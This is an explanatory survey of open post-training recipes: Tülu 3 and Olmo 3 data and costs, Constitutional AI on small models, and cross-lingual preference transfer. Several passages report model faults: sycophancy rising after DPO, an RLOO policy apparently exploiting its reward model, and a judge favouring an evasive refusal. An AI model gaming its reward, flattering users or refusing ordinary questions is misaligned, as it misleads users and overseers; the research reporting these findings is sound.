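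Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, goes through the same stages but starts from Ai2's own pretrained model. Ai2 has since released newer models, including Olmo Hybrid in March 2026.

### Prompts and supervised answers

Tülu 3's supervised stage used 939,344 examples. Most of the prompts came from public collections such as WildChat, which contains logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models. To cover more mathematics, coding and precise instructions, the researchers generated about 285,000 examples. They gave a model a short description of an imaginary person, such as a dry cleaner, and asked for a problem this person might pose. GPT-4o wrote the answers for mathematics and instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

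For Tülu 3, Ai2 replaced most of the work that contractors had done for InstructGPT with distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. But people had written about 117,000 of the training examples for three older public projects (Aya, OpenAssistant and No Robots). Ai2 got these for free, and there were nine times as many of them as the answers OpenAI's contractors wrote.

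The researchers also removed one kind of data at a time and retrained the 8B model. Without the mathematics data, its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the examples based on imaginary people, its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 72.8 to 53.6. General chat data did not make up for either loss.

Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, needed more data. The 7B model trained on 2.27 million examples, many of them with reasoning written by two open Chinese models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. According to *Olmo 3*, the researchers filtered out examples that mentioned other developers, contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. A developer who distills from another company's model needs such filters because the new model can also learn the original's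 identity, language habits and political values.

### Preference pairs from an AI judge

For the preference stage, several open and commercial models answered each prompt. GPT-4o graded four answers per prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and the researchers drew the rejected one at random from the other three. This produced about 270,000 pairs for the 8B model and 335,000 for the 70B model. At a dollar or more per human label, the smaller set would have cost at least $270,000.

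Some of the pairs included an answer from the Tülu 3 model that had just finished supervised fine-tuning. Adding these on-policy answers improved the average result, and a mixture of on-policy answers and answers from other models worked best. Using more distinct prompts also helped, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not necessarily help. The choice of judge made little difference. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, gave results within a point of GPT-4o's.

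The researchers compared DPO with PPO using a learned reward model. PPO scored about the same or slightly lower, but took 28 hours on two eight-GPU machines (448 GPU hours), while DPO took 4 hours on one (32 GPU hours). They also tried generating new preference pairs during DPO training, and fine-tuning on the best of many sampled answers. Neither improved the results enough to justify the extra computing.

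For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 dropped the judge from this stage. For each prompt, it took the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B, assuming the larger model's answer was usually better. This method, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between the two answers. Further supervised training on the 32B model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but training on similar answers paired with bad ones improved it. Ai2 used 200,000 such pairs.

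### Rewards from automatic checks

In the last stage of Tülu 3, a program checks each answer. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final result with the known solution. For an instruction such as "answer in three sentences and mention the dryer", it counts the sentences and looks for the word. The reward is

reward = 10 if the answer passes the check, 0 if it fails,

minus the usual penalty for drifting. Lambert and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. Adding a learned reward model's score to the check seemed only to add noise.

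The check doesn't measure whether the advice about the stain is good, so three sentences of nonsense about a dryer would also earn 10 points. The penalty for drifting therefore still matters, because the model's average score on other tests could fall if the penalty is weak.

Tülu 3 used PPO here, with a value model that started from a reward model's weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2's next project switched its 32B model to GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt, and no longer needed a reward model. Olmo 3 also uses a form of GRPO, with roughly 100,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, instructions and general chat. A language model scores the chat answers. The software discards any group of answers that all earn the same reward and draws replacements to keep the batch full.

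### GPU hours and dollars

The table gives Tülu 3's final runs on Nvidia H100 cards, priced at the $2 an hour that Ai2 later used for Olmo 3.

| Final run | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32 cards × 6 hours = 192 | 64 × 50 = 3,200 |
| DPO | 8 × 10 = 80 | 64 × 19 = 1,216 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 65 = 520 | 48 × 60 = 2,880 |
| Total GPU hours | 792 | 7,296 |
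| Cost at $2 per GPU hour | $1,584 | $14,592 |

These sums leave out the reward model, the answers and grades bought from OpenAI and Anthropic, the staff and the experiments. Lambert's rule that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final runs would add $16,000 to $158,000 for the 8B model alone.

Olmo 3 cost far more. Training the 32B Think model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at the same price, and nine of those days went to post-training. To choose a learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, Ai2 ran four candidates at once on 256 cards each for 36 hours. This took

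4 × 256 × 36 = 36,864 GPU hours, or about $74,000,

which is five times the cost of all three final runs for Tülu 3 70B.

After the release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension alone took 112,896 GPU hours, or about $226,000. The scores were still rising when Ai2 ran out of compute for it. Between 2024 and 2025, the cost of post-training at this one nonprofit rose from an amount many university groups could pay to one that few could, mainly because the models now write long reasoning.

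### Capability gains from each stage

The averages below exclude safety, which Ai2's published average for Tülu 3 includes. The tests differ between the two models, so only the changes along each row are informative.

| Average capability score | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, 11 tests | 57.4 | 62.3 | 62.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, 16 tests | 61.9 | 64.1 | 66.9 |

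DPO gave Tülu 3 most of its gain, but almost 40% of that gain came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 12.4 to 33.5. A GPT-4 model judges that test, so its scores may favour a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences. The competition mathematics score also rose, from 31.5 to 42.0, while the score on one coding test fell by about two points. Reinforcement learning then improved the three skills it trained (word problems rose from 84.3 to 87.6, for example) and changed the other eight scores by at most about a point.

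For Olmo 3, reinforcement learning added more than DPO did. More than half of the gain from reinforcement learning came from two tests of how well the model follows precise instructions. IFEval rose from 75.9 to 88.2, and IFBench, which uses unfamiliar kinds of constraints, rose from 28.3 to 41.6. The improvement therefore carried over to new constraints, although the model still failed most of them.

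### Safety results

Tülu 3's safety score averages six tests. They measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones, and some also measure whether it answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. The Olmo 3 score comes from a later evaluation of a reasoning model and isn't directly comparable.

| Safety score | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
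|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

In Tülu 3, the stage that raised capability most also lowered safety. One possible reason is that GPT-4o graded responses on four criteria that did not include harmlessness. The final 8B model still scored well above Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on safety, where Meta's model scored 75.2.

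Most of this safety came from about 111,000 supervised examples, 12% of the total. When the researchers left them out, the safety score after supervised fine-tuning fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the capability scores barely changed. A small developer can therefore add or omit safety training with almost no effect on capabilities, and ordinary benchmarks won't reveal the omission. OpenThinker3 7B, another open reasoning model, matches the supervised fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 Think 7B on a standard mathematics test (94.5 against 94.4) but scores only 31.6 on safety.

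Refusal tests also miss some faults, such as sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7B Olmo 3 model agreed with users when it shouldn't. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The model's preference data included 125,000 delta-learning pairs, which were made without a judge, and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the judged pairs alone.

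### Who paid for the rest

In its launch post, also titled *Tülu 3*, Interconnects promised that anyone could fine-tune Llama 3.1 to match the original GPT-4 on tasks they care about. Good evidence supports this optimism. Tülu 3 8B averages 62.9 on the 11 capability tests, compared with 61.0 for Meta's Instruct model, which was built from the same pretrained network on a much larger budget. About half of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, but even a tie would be impressive, since the final training cost $1,584.

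The other reading is that Ai2 could spend so little because other developers had already paid for much of the work. Meta had paid for the pretraining, a stage that took 47 of the 56 days spent on Olmo 3 and about $2.3 million of that model's cost. OpenAI and Anthropic had paid to build the models that wrote the answers and graded them in place of Ai2's own raters. Those models had been partly shaped by human labels that the two companies bought.

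The second reading explains the low price better. Tülu 3 shows that a developer can cheaply approach the level of existing models, but not that anyone could have trained GPT-4o this way. Imitation also reached a limit with Olmo 3, which got worse when trained on more of Qwen3's answers. The gains from contrasting pairs and automatic checks are harder to attribute to stronger models, since a program can verify a sum without one. But the model that made these gains had already learned to reason from QwQ and R1.

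Dependence on other developers has legal consequences too. The model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B SFT* places the Tülu 3 models under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence and describes them as intended for research and education. That licence requires the names of derived models to start with "Llama", and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. OpenAI's terms in 2024 barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic had a similar rule. These terms would seldom be a problem for a university, but they might be for a company selling its own chatbot. It is less clear whether such terms bind someone who only downloads the finished dataset and never signed up with OpenAI.

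Olmo 3.1 avoids some of these limits. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page lists it under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, and DeepSeek permits training on R1's answers. But Ai2 still used GPT-4.1 to write tests for code and a GPT model to judge some preference pairs.

Suppliers of open models can also stop releasing them. Alibaba did not release the pretrained version of Qwen3 32B, probably for competitive reasons, according to Interconnects' post on *Olmo 3*. Ai2 adopted delta learning for its reasoning model partly because there were too few open reasoning models to supply varied answers. A small developer who relies on a particular teacher model may have to change the recipe if the next version is not released.

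### What a smaller team can reproduce

With one machine of eight H100s, a team could repeat all three final runs of Tülu 3 8B in about four days, if supervised fine-tuning slows in proportion to the number of GPUs. The data are public, so the team would not have to pay for GPT-4o. A team that started from Ai2's released fine-tuned model could run DPO alone, which would take ten hours and cost $160. Some of the preference pairs contain that model's own answers, so they would still be on-policy, which they would not be with a different starting model.

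The training settings may not carry over either. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that Ai2 needed much higher learning rates when it moved the Tülu 3 recipe from Llama 3.1 to its own OLMo 2. Scaling up within a model family seems easier. Ai2 developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models of 7B or smaller before applying it to the 32B model, and its *Olmo 3* announcement describes Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B as the 7B recipe applied to a much larger model.

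Small teams can also copy Ai2's way of testing data. For Olmo 3, the researchers trained on a base set of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one source at a time, and compared the results. Each test used less than a tenth of the full dataset. Adding the precise-instruction data raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4.

Other teams may not need to run the training at all. *Represented but misread* (2026) used released checkpoints from each stage of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 to study what post-training changed. Apertus runs reinforcement learning before DPO, so the order of the stages is not settled. Teams that do want to train can use the five open pretrained models announced in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026), which have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and are intended for research with modest computing. A day later, Ai2's *Introducing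 DR Tulu 2* presented an open 4-billion-parameter research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning of a 70B model needs about 1,120 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer data, but eight H100s hold only 640 GB, so the team would need adapters or slower storage. Repeating the 21-day extension that produced Olmo 3.1 Think would take those eight cards about 588 days, even if the model fit in their memory.

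## Constitutional AI on small models

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 learned mostly from stronger models' answers. In Constitutional AI, a model learns mainly from its own answers, so faults in those answers can end up in the training data. Anthropic developed the method at 52 billion parameters and found that smaller models were worse at judging harm. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang of Stanford University tried the method on Meta's Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters. The model became safer but also began to repeat itself.

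### Zhang's replication on Llama 3-8B

Zhang first fine-tuned the model on Alpaca-GPT4, a public set of instructions with answers by GPT-4, so that it could hold a conversation. The model then answered harmful questions from Anthropic's public data. Asked which bank robbers had been best at getting away with it, for example, it started a list with John Dillinger. Zhang then drew one of Anthropic's principles at random and had the model criticize and revise its answer. The revised answer about bank robbers stressed how serious robbery is. Zhang collected 11,000 such conversations and used 10,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning.

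The fine-tuned model then answered each harmful question twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer in each pair. Zhang collected about 6,000 pairs, set aside 1,000 for testing, and dropped the 3% in which GPT-4o had no clear preference. For the last stage, Zhang used DPO instead of PPO.

| | Before Constitutional AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first answer | 6.84 | 6.63 |
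| MT-Bench, follow-up answer | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model went along with. Zhang reports a reduction of 40.8%, which is relative:

(71 − 42) / 71 = 0.408.

In absolute terms, the rate fell by 29 percentage points, and the model still complied with 42% of the requests. The abstract says this result is from MT-Bench, but the results table lists HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The table is almost certainly right, because MT-Bench grades ordinary two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

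The average MT-Bench score fell by 9.8%, and more than four fifths of the drop came from the follow-up answers. Zhang's description mentions only harmful questions at both stages, whereas Anthropic had also included ordinary requests, so some loss of helpfulness was likely at any model size. GPT-4o judged only harmlessness. In the printed example about bank robbers, it preferred an answer that declined because the question would take "an immense amount of research", the kind of evasive answer Anthropic had designed its method to get rid of.

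### Repeated endings and model collapse

Some of the final model's answers did not stop properly. In one, the model thanked the user, wished them a great day, offered further help, and then kept repeating nearly the same lines. Zhang calls this model collapse, a term for the decline of models trained on model-generated text. In the usual account, each new model copies the previous one's mistakes and loses some of its rarer wording, so the text becomes worse and more uniform with every generation.

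"Repetition" describes the fault observed in Zhang's model better than "collapse". The model went through only two stages of training on its own text, and its average score of 5.46 does not suggest that it had become unusable. The paper also does not report how many answers looped.

Zhang traced the repetition to the revisions, many of which ended in a string of identical emojis. The small model learned from these to repeat itself at the end of a response. This explanation is plausible because a language model predicts each word from the text so far. Once it has written the same farewell twice, the text resembles the repetitive endings in its training data, and a third farewell becomes more likely.

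But Zhang goes further and concludes that self-improvement is an emergent property, meaning an ability that appears only in larger models. According to the paper, Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model avoided the problem, probably because of its greater capacity. Zhang did not train a large model on the same revisions, and the two projects differed in much more than size:

| | Anthropic | Zhang |
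|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 52 billion | 8 billion |
| Model that wrote the revisions | trained with RLHF for helpfulness | fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers |
| Revisions per prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Prompts for the revisions | 182,831 | 11,000 |
| Human comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | none |
| Last stage | PPO with a reward model | DPO |

Anthropic's revisions may have contained fewer emojis. Large models can pick up stock phrases too, as Anthropic's over-trained models did. To separate the effects of model size and data, a researcher would need at least four runs, such as training Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, once each on raw revisions and once each on cleaned ones. Zhang trained only the smaller model, and only on raw revisions.

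Later writers have nevertheless repeated the conclusion as a fact about small models. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites the Llama 3-8B result as showing that the extra synthetic data can make smaller models collapse.

### Cleaning the training data

Zhang's first paper suggested having a stronger model clean the revisions before fine-tuning. Zhang tried this with GPT-4o-mini in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a later course project at Stanford. Zhang instructed the model to reduce repeated sentences to one, delete emojis and cut off unfinished endings, without adding anything, changing the meaning, or making a refusal weaker or stronger.

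Zhang applied this cleaning first to the revisions and later to the pairs of answers that GPT-4o would compare. Zhang cleaned the pairs because a model fine-tuned on clean text can still produce some repetition, which DPO might reinforce. In all, GPT-4o-mini processed about 22,000 texts.

During DPO, the share of pairs in which the model favoured GPT-4o's choice rose from 32% to 68%. The model's entropy (its uncertainty about the next word) fell only slightly, from 1.20 to 1.14. It would be expected to fall sharply if the model were stuck repeating a few phrases. Zhang concludes that the model did not collapse during this run and that data quality is a large part of the problem.

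The evidence for this is weak, because the original fault appeared when the model wrote answers, and the project reports only measurements from training. Zhang notes that the new curves resemble the healthy portion of those from the first study, whose model went on to loop. Zhang also prepared direct tests of repetition but reports no results from them. One is the share of word sequences that repeat earlier ones:

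repetition = 1 − (number of different sequences / total number of sequences).

An answer that consists of "Have a great day" three times has 11 pairs of neighbouring words but only 4 different ones, so its score is 1 − 4/11 = 0.64. Another test counts the answers whose last sentence or last four words appeared earlier in the same answer. The project gives no MT-Bench score or attack success rate for the new model.

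Even good results on these tests would not have isolated the effect of cleaning, since Zhang did not repeat the run on uncleaned data and trained on 9,844 preference pairs, about twice as many as before. The second cleaning may also have a drawback, because DPO teaches the model to avoid loops when a looping answer stays in the data as the rejected one, and cleaning both answers removes those examples.

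### Recognizing harm and criticizing one's own answer

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested the critique and revision steps without any training. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason (R1-Llama), Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They first removed the models' refusals so that any safe revision would result from the critique, not from earlier safety training.

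Each model answered 90 harmful requests, 15 from each of six categories. It then criticized each answer under instructions to look for anything harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, and rewrote the answer based on the critique.

The two Llama models improved most, and R1-Llama's revisions contained no harmful content in several categories. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less. Their critiques often missed the harm, and some suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. When Llama 3.1 failed, it usually identified the problem but only added warnings and left the harmful content in place.

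All four models could still recognize harm in multiple-choice questions. The table gives their scores after the researchers had removed the refusals.

| Model | Illegal activities, multiple choice | Everyday morality, yes or no | Improvement from self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama 8B | 77.4% | 56.2% | largest |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.8% | 59.4% | large |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.3% | 71.8% | limited |
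| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.1% | 53.7% | limited |

Qwen2.5 could pick out the harmful option from a list, but on the yes-or-no test, where guessing would score about 50%, it nearly always answered that the situation was not wrong. Chacón Menke and Tan conclude that these models have the knowledge but don't reliably apply it in an open-ended critique, and they suggest writing different prompts for each model family.

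Neither test predicted which models would critique their own answers well. R1-Llama had the lowest multiple-choice score of the four models but improved the most, perhaps because it reasons before it answers. Reading a sample of a small model's critiques is therefore a better way to judge whether it can do the critique step than relying on a safety benchmark.

The comparison between model families is less certain. Removing the refusals hardly affected the Llama models' other abilities, but Qwen2.5 lost 20 points on the morality test and 9 on school mathematics. Its poor critiques may therefore be due to that step rather than to a trait of the family. The samples were also so small that a single answer changes a category's result by almost 7 points. The models were all about the same size, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of scale, though the largest, Gemma 2, was one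 of the two that did poorly.

### What too little data looks like

Because Constitutional AI needs a model that follows instructions, most later projects start from a finished chat model, which has usually had some safety training. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a call for community projects, therefore suggested repeating Constitutional AI from a model that has only been pretrained. The personal blog post *Constitutional AI from Base Models* describes an attempt to do this with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

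The developer used only six human-written answers to teach the model to follow instructions. The pipeline then critiqued answers under 18 principles and produced four revisions of each. DPO used 42 preference pairs, with the revised answer preferred in each pair. The developer repeated the training with ten different random seeds and tested each resulting model on 24 requests designed to get around a model's safeguards.

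The attack success rate fell from 88.75% before DPO to 87.92% after it. The test used 24 requests with ten seeds each, so this was a drop from 213 to 211 successful attacks out of 240 answers.

The training curves looked much better. The model learned to favour the revised answer in 80–100% of the training pairs, by a margin of 8 to 12 in the DPO loss. A margin of 8 corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.97% for the preferred answer. The model had in effect memorized the 42 pairs and learned almost nothing that applied to new requests.

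An earlier version, tested before the developer fixed several bugs, appeared to cut successful attacks by half. Results across its eight random seeds ranged from a 4% improvement to a 71% improvement, so a developer who ran it once could have reported either a failure or a great success. The project took about 300 training runs over ten days, and half of the computing went to debugging. In one case, the judge model was producing formatting markers instead of grades.

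The developer estimates that the experiment would cost $50–60 with 1,000 pairs, $500–600 with 10,000 and at least $8,000 at Anthropic's scale. Model size was probably not the main obstacle, though the post cites Zhang's result, which it attributes to the wrong authors, as a sign that 3 billion parameters may be near the minimum size.

### Model size and model family in 2026

Newer experiments compare models of different sizes, although none repeats Zhang's training on a larger model. In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's four rounds of critique and revision on 1,000 adversarial prompts, without training the models. They also tried a single round in which the model received relevant articles of the French penal code. GPT-5 judged the answers.

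| Harmful answers | Original | After four rounds with Anthropic's principles | After one round with legal articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |

The smallest model was the worst both before and after the four rounds, which removed 63% of Mistral's harmful answers and 74% of Qwen's. These models differ in age and family as well as size, and the researchers ran Mistral in a more heavily compressed form, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to size. But a 7B model can clearly correct many of its own harmful answers.

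*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test of model size because it uses two sizes from each of two families, Gemma 4 (12 and 31 billion parameters) and Qwen (9 and 27 billion). Its constitutions describe a cautious attitude to money. The model should take a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip for $100, but should still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a guaranteed $5.

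All four models followed the constitution well when it was in the prompt. The researchers then trained each model to behave the same way without the constitution in the prompt. Both Gemma models roughly matched their prompted versions on the main test, but the Qwen models improved much less. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma learned the behaviour better than a Qwen model more than twice its size. On other question formats, however, the best Qwen versions outperformed their prompted versions, so the ranking of the families depends on the test.

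The Gemma models also barely changed during about the first two million tokens of training, then improved sharply. A developer who stopped early to save money would have concluded that the method did not work on these models.

### What a stronger model can supply

In Zhang's first experiment, the model learned to loop even though GPT-4o was the judge. A judge can only choose between the answers it receives and can't repair training data from an earlier stage. A judge also doesn't always need to be strong, since Google improved a small summarization model with a judge of the same size.

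*Dense, on-policy, or both?* (2026), by the AI company Baseten, also found that a strong judge was not enough. Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harmful requests, using a shortened version of Anthropic's constitution that the model never saw. They then tested whether it would point out the faulty premises in 50 nonsensical questions from unrelated fields.

Reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge brought no improvement on this test. Another method, self-distillation, did. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the same model reads that answer with the constitution in its prompt. Each word then receives its own score:

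score = log(probability with the constitution) − log(probability without it).

If the copy gives a word a probability of 20% and the model in training gives it 5%, the score is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the word more likely. The resulting model matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the nonsense questions and still answered sensible versions of similar questions. When the copy wrote the answers as well as scoring them, the gain disappeared.

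So a 4B model could already apply a constitution placed in its prompt, and it needed no stronger teacher model to learn to follow the constitution when it was no longer in the prompt. The test used only fifty questions from one benchmark, though, and did not measure harmful answers. Zhang's model, Llama 3-8B, dates from 2024, and a recent small chat model is probably a better starting point.

Some small models need more help finding the harm in an answer. In *Statutory AI*, Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorted each prompt into a legal category, such as fraud or violence, which determined the articles the small model received. With these articles, Mistral 7B left fewer harmful answers after one round than after four rounds with general principles, and took less than half the time. This improvement is partly due to the larger model, which identified the type of harm.

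A larger model can do the same job during training. At Samsung, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) removed the existing safety training from four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, then trained them again (*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*). Each model wrote several answers to harmful requests, and evaluator models with 8 and 13 billion parameters scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The researchers used these scores to build about 1,000 preference pairs in each of five to eight stages.

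The models' safety scores on adversarial prompts improved by an average of 41%, and were 17% better than those of the same models trained on about 70,000 human-labeled examples. Scores on general benchmarks did not fall. Saha and colleagues used no written constitution, but their results suggest that 8 billion parameters are enough for a model to learn safety from its own answers.

Cleaner and more varied text can reduce the repetition. In *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred answers for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, following constitutions that described personalities such as "loving" or "sarcastic". Each small model then generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself for a further round of fine-tuning. The conversations were much more varied than the reflections,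 and including them made collapse less severe.

The GLM model that had acted as teacher also judged the answers, and in 75–88% of comparisons it rated the final ones more coherent than those from before training on self-generated data. It may have favoured answers in its own style. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as Zhang's model, learned from a large amount of its own text without falling into loops. Maiya and colleagues were training personalities and did not test whether the models refused harmful requests.

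Clean data from a strong critic is of little use if the model already behaves as intended. Morishige, in *I tried teaching Classmethod's culture CLP to Nemotron 9B-v2*, had Claude Haiku criticize and revise a 9B model's answers according to a company's ten workplace principles. This produced 584 preference pairs, and generating the data and testing cost only $1.72 in fees. The model's average score for following the principles started at 4.76 out of 5, which left almost no room for improvement, and ended at 4.75.

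Helpfulness needs its own labels, which a stronger model can also supply if the developer asks for them. Zhang used the judge to assess only harmlessness. Saha and colleagues collected helpfulness scores too, but gave them a weight of 0.01 in training, against 0.99 for safety. Their models' helpfulness scores on harmless prompts fell by about 4%.

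## Training in one language and use in another

InstructGPT could follow some instructions in French although nearly all its training data was in English. OpenAI tested this only by trying out prompts. The AI company Cohere measured such transfer directly in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024), which compared preference training in English alone with training in five languages and in 23.

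The experiment started from Aya 23, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Cohere had pretrained and fine-tuned it on 23 languages but had given it no preference training, so later changes in its answers came from the experiment.

### Cohere's experiment with 23 languages

The researchers took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Cohere's Command model, which works mainly in English, answered each prompt in English, and the researchers translated its answer. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for several languages, answered in the language of the prompt. A Cohere reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. The pairs therefore taught Aya 23, among other things, to avoid text that reads like a translation.

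Dang and colleagues chose this design because of the results of an earlier project, Okapi, which had trained models in 26 languages on translated preference data. Multilingual models with no preference training later outperformed Okapi's models.

The researchers tried both DPO and an online method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). Like GRPO, RLOO is reinforcement learning without a value model. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the advantage of each is its own reward minus the average reward of the others. With two answers per prompt, as here,

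A₁ = r₁ − r₂ and A₂ = r₂ − r₁.

If two Turkish answers about the wine stain score 1.4 and 0.4, the first gets an advantage of 1 and the second gets −1.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model with the original Aya 23 on 200 new prompts per language. Ties were possible, so a model could win less than 50% of the comparisons and still be an improvement. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points. The last two columns cover only languages that were missing from the preference data.

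| Preference data | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, all 23 languages | DPO, missing languages | RLOO, missing languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 2.7 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 4.7 | 18.6 | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 9.9 | 16.0 | – | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 11.2 | 16.4 | – | – |

Training in English alone helped the other 22 languages a little. Replacing four fifths of the English prompts with Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese ones helped far more, including in the 18 languages that still had no preference data. Extending the training to all 23 languages did not improve RLOO's results further on this test, though it raised the win rate on a summarization test from 65.1% to 70.7%.

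English seemed to benefit too. With RLOO, the trained model's lead over the original model in English grew from 9 points to 25 when the five-language mixture replaced the English one. But with 200 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the size of this gain is uncertain, much more so than the averages over 23 languages.

RLOO's advantage over DPO may come partly from on-policy data, because it trained on Aya 23's own answers, scored by the reward model, while DPO trained on answers from the Command models. RLOO was also less predictable. Its largest run got much worse after half a pass through the data, and the table gives the best checkpoint. Dang and colleagues suspect that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model, which may have more weaknesses in some languages than in others. Many of the runs took up to five days on eight H100s, or 960 GPU hours, which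 would cost $1,920 at $2 per GPU hour.

All 23 languages were in Aya 23's pretraining and fine-tuning data, including those missing from the preference data. The experiment therefore shows that preference training transfers between languages the model was already trained on. It didn't test transfer to languages the model has barely been trained on, and neither Swahili nor Bengali is among the 23.

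*RLHF*, a later survey by Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025), describes this work differently from the original paper. According to the survey, GPT-4 scored the preference pairs, the reward model was built on an older network called XLM-R, and the win rate rose by 54.4 percentage points. In the original paper, Cohere's own reward model ranked the pairs, and 54.4% is the win rate itself, with a loss rate of 35.8%. The survey also gives results for 15 languages missing from the preference data, although the paper had 22 such languages after English-only training and 18 after five-language training. It also lists the wrong authors for the paper.

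### How preferences cross from one language to another

English preference training can change a model's Turkish answers because one network handles both languages. During pretraining, a multilingual model learns to represent a concept such as a wine stain in partly the same way whatever language the question is in. An update that makes its English advice more thorough therefore also affects its Turkish advice. This transfer adds nothing to the cost of training, but it depends on how well pretraining has linked the two languages.

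A developer can also translate English comparisons into Turkish and train on the translations. The model gets direct practice in Turkish, but it also picks up the translator's mistakes.

The developer can also have the model write Turkish answers and score them with a reward model trained on English preferences. This requires Turkish prompts but no Turkish labels. Its success depends on whether the reward model's scores are also informative for Turkish text.

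### Scoring foreign answers with English preferences

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, tested this last approach. They used a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through DPO in English. A model trained with DPO can double as a reward model, so the researchers used it to score its own answers:

score = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − α · length of y

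Here y is an answer in, say, Spanish, and x is the question in English with an added instruction to reply only in Spanish. The model is π after DPO and π_ref before it. The answer scores well if English preference training has made it more probable. The last term penalizes length.

The researchers compared this score with three alternatives on 100 pairs of answers per language, using GPT-4o's choices as the standard. The right-hand column averages the results for Spanish, Russian, German and French.

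| How the answers were scored | English | Four other languages |
|---|---|---|
| English question, original answer | 71% | 65% |
| Question and answer both in the other language | 71% | 56% |
| English question, answer translated into English | 71% | 47% |
| Separate reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena | 65% | 62% |

Translating the answers into English worked no better than random guessing, even though it keeps everything in the language the model was trained to judge. Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorts the answers. The score also depends on the probability of each word, and translation replaces the model's original words. With only 400 pairs, the small lead over the Chatbot Arena model could be due to chance.

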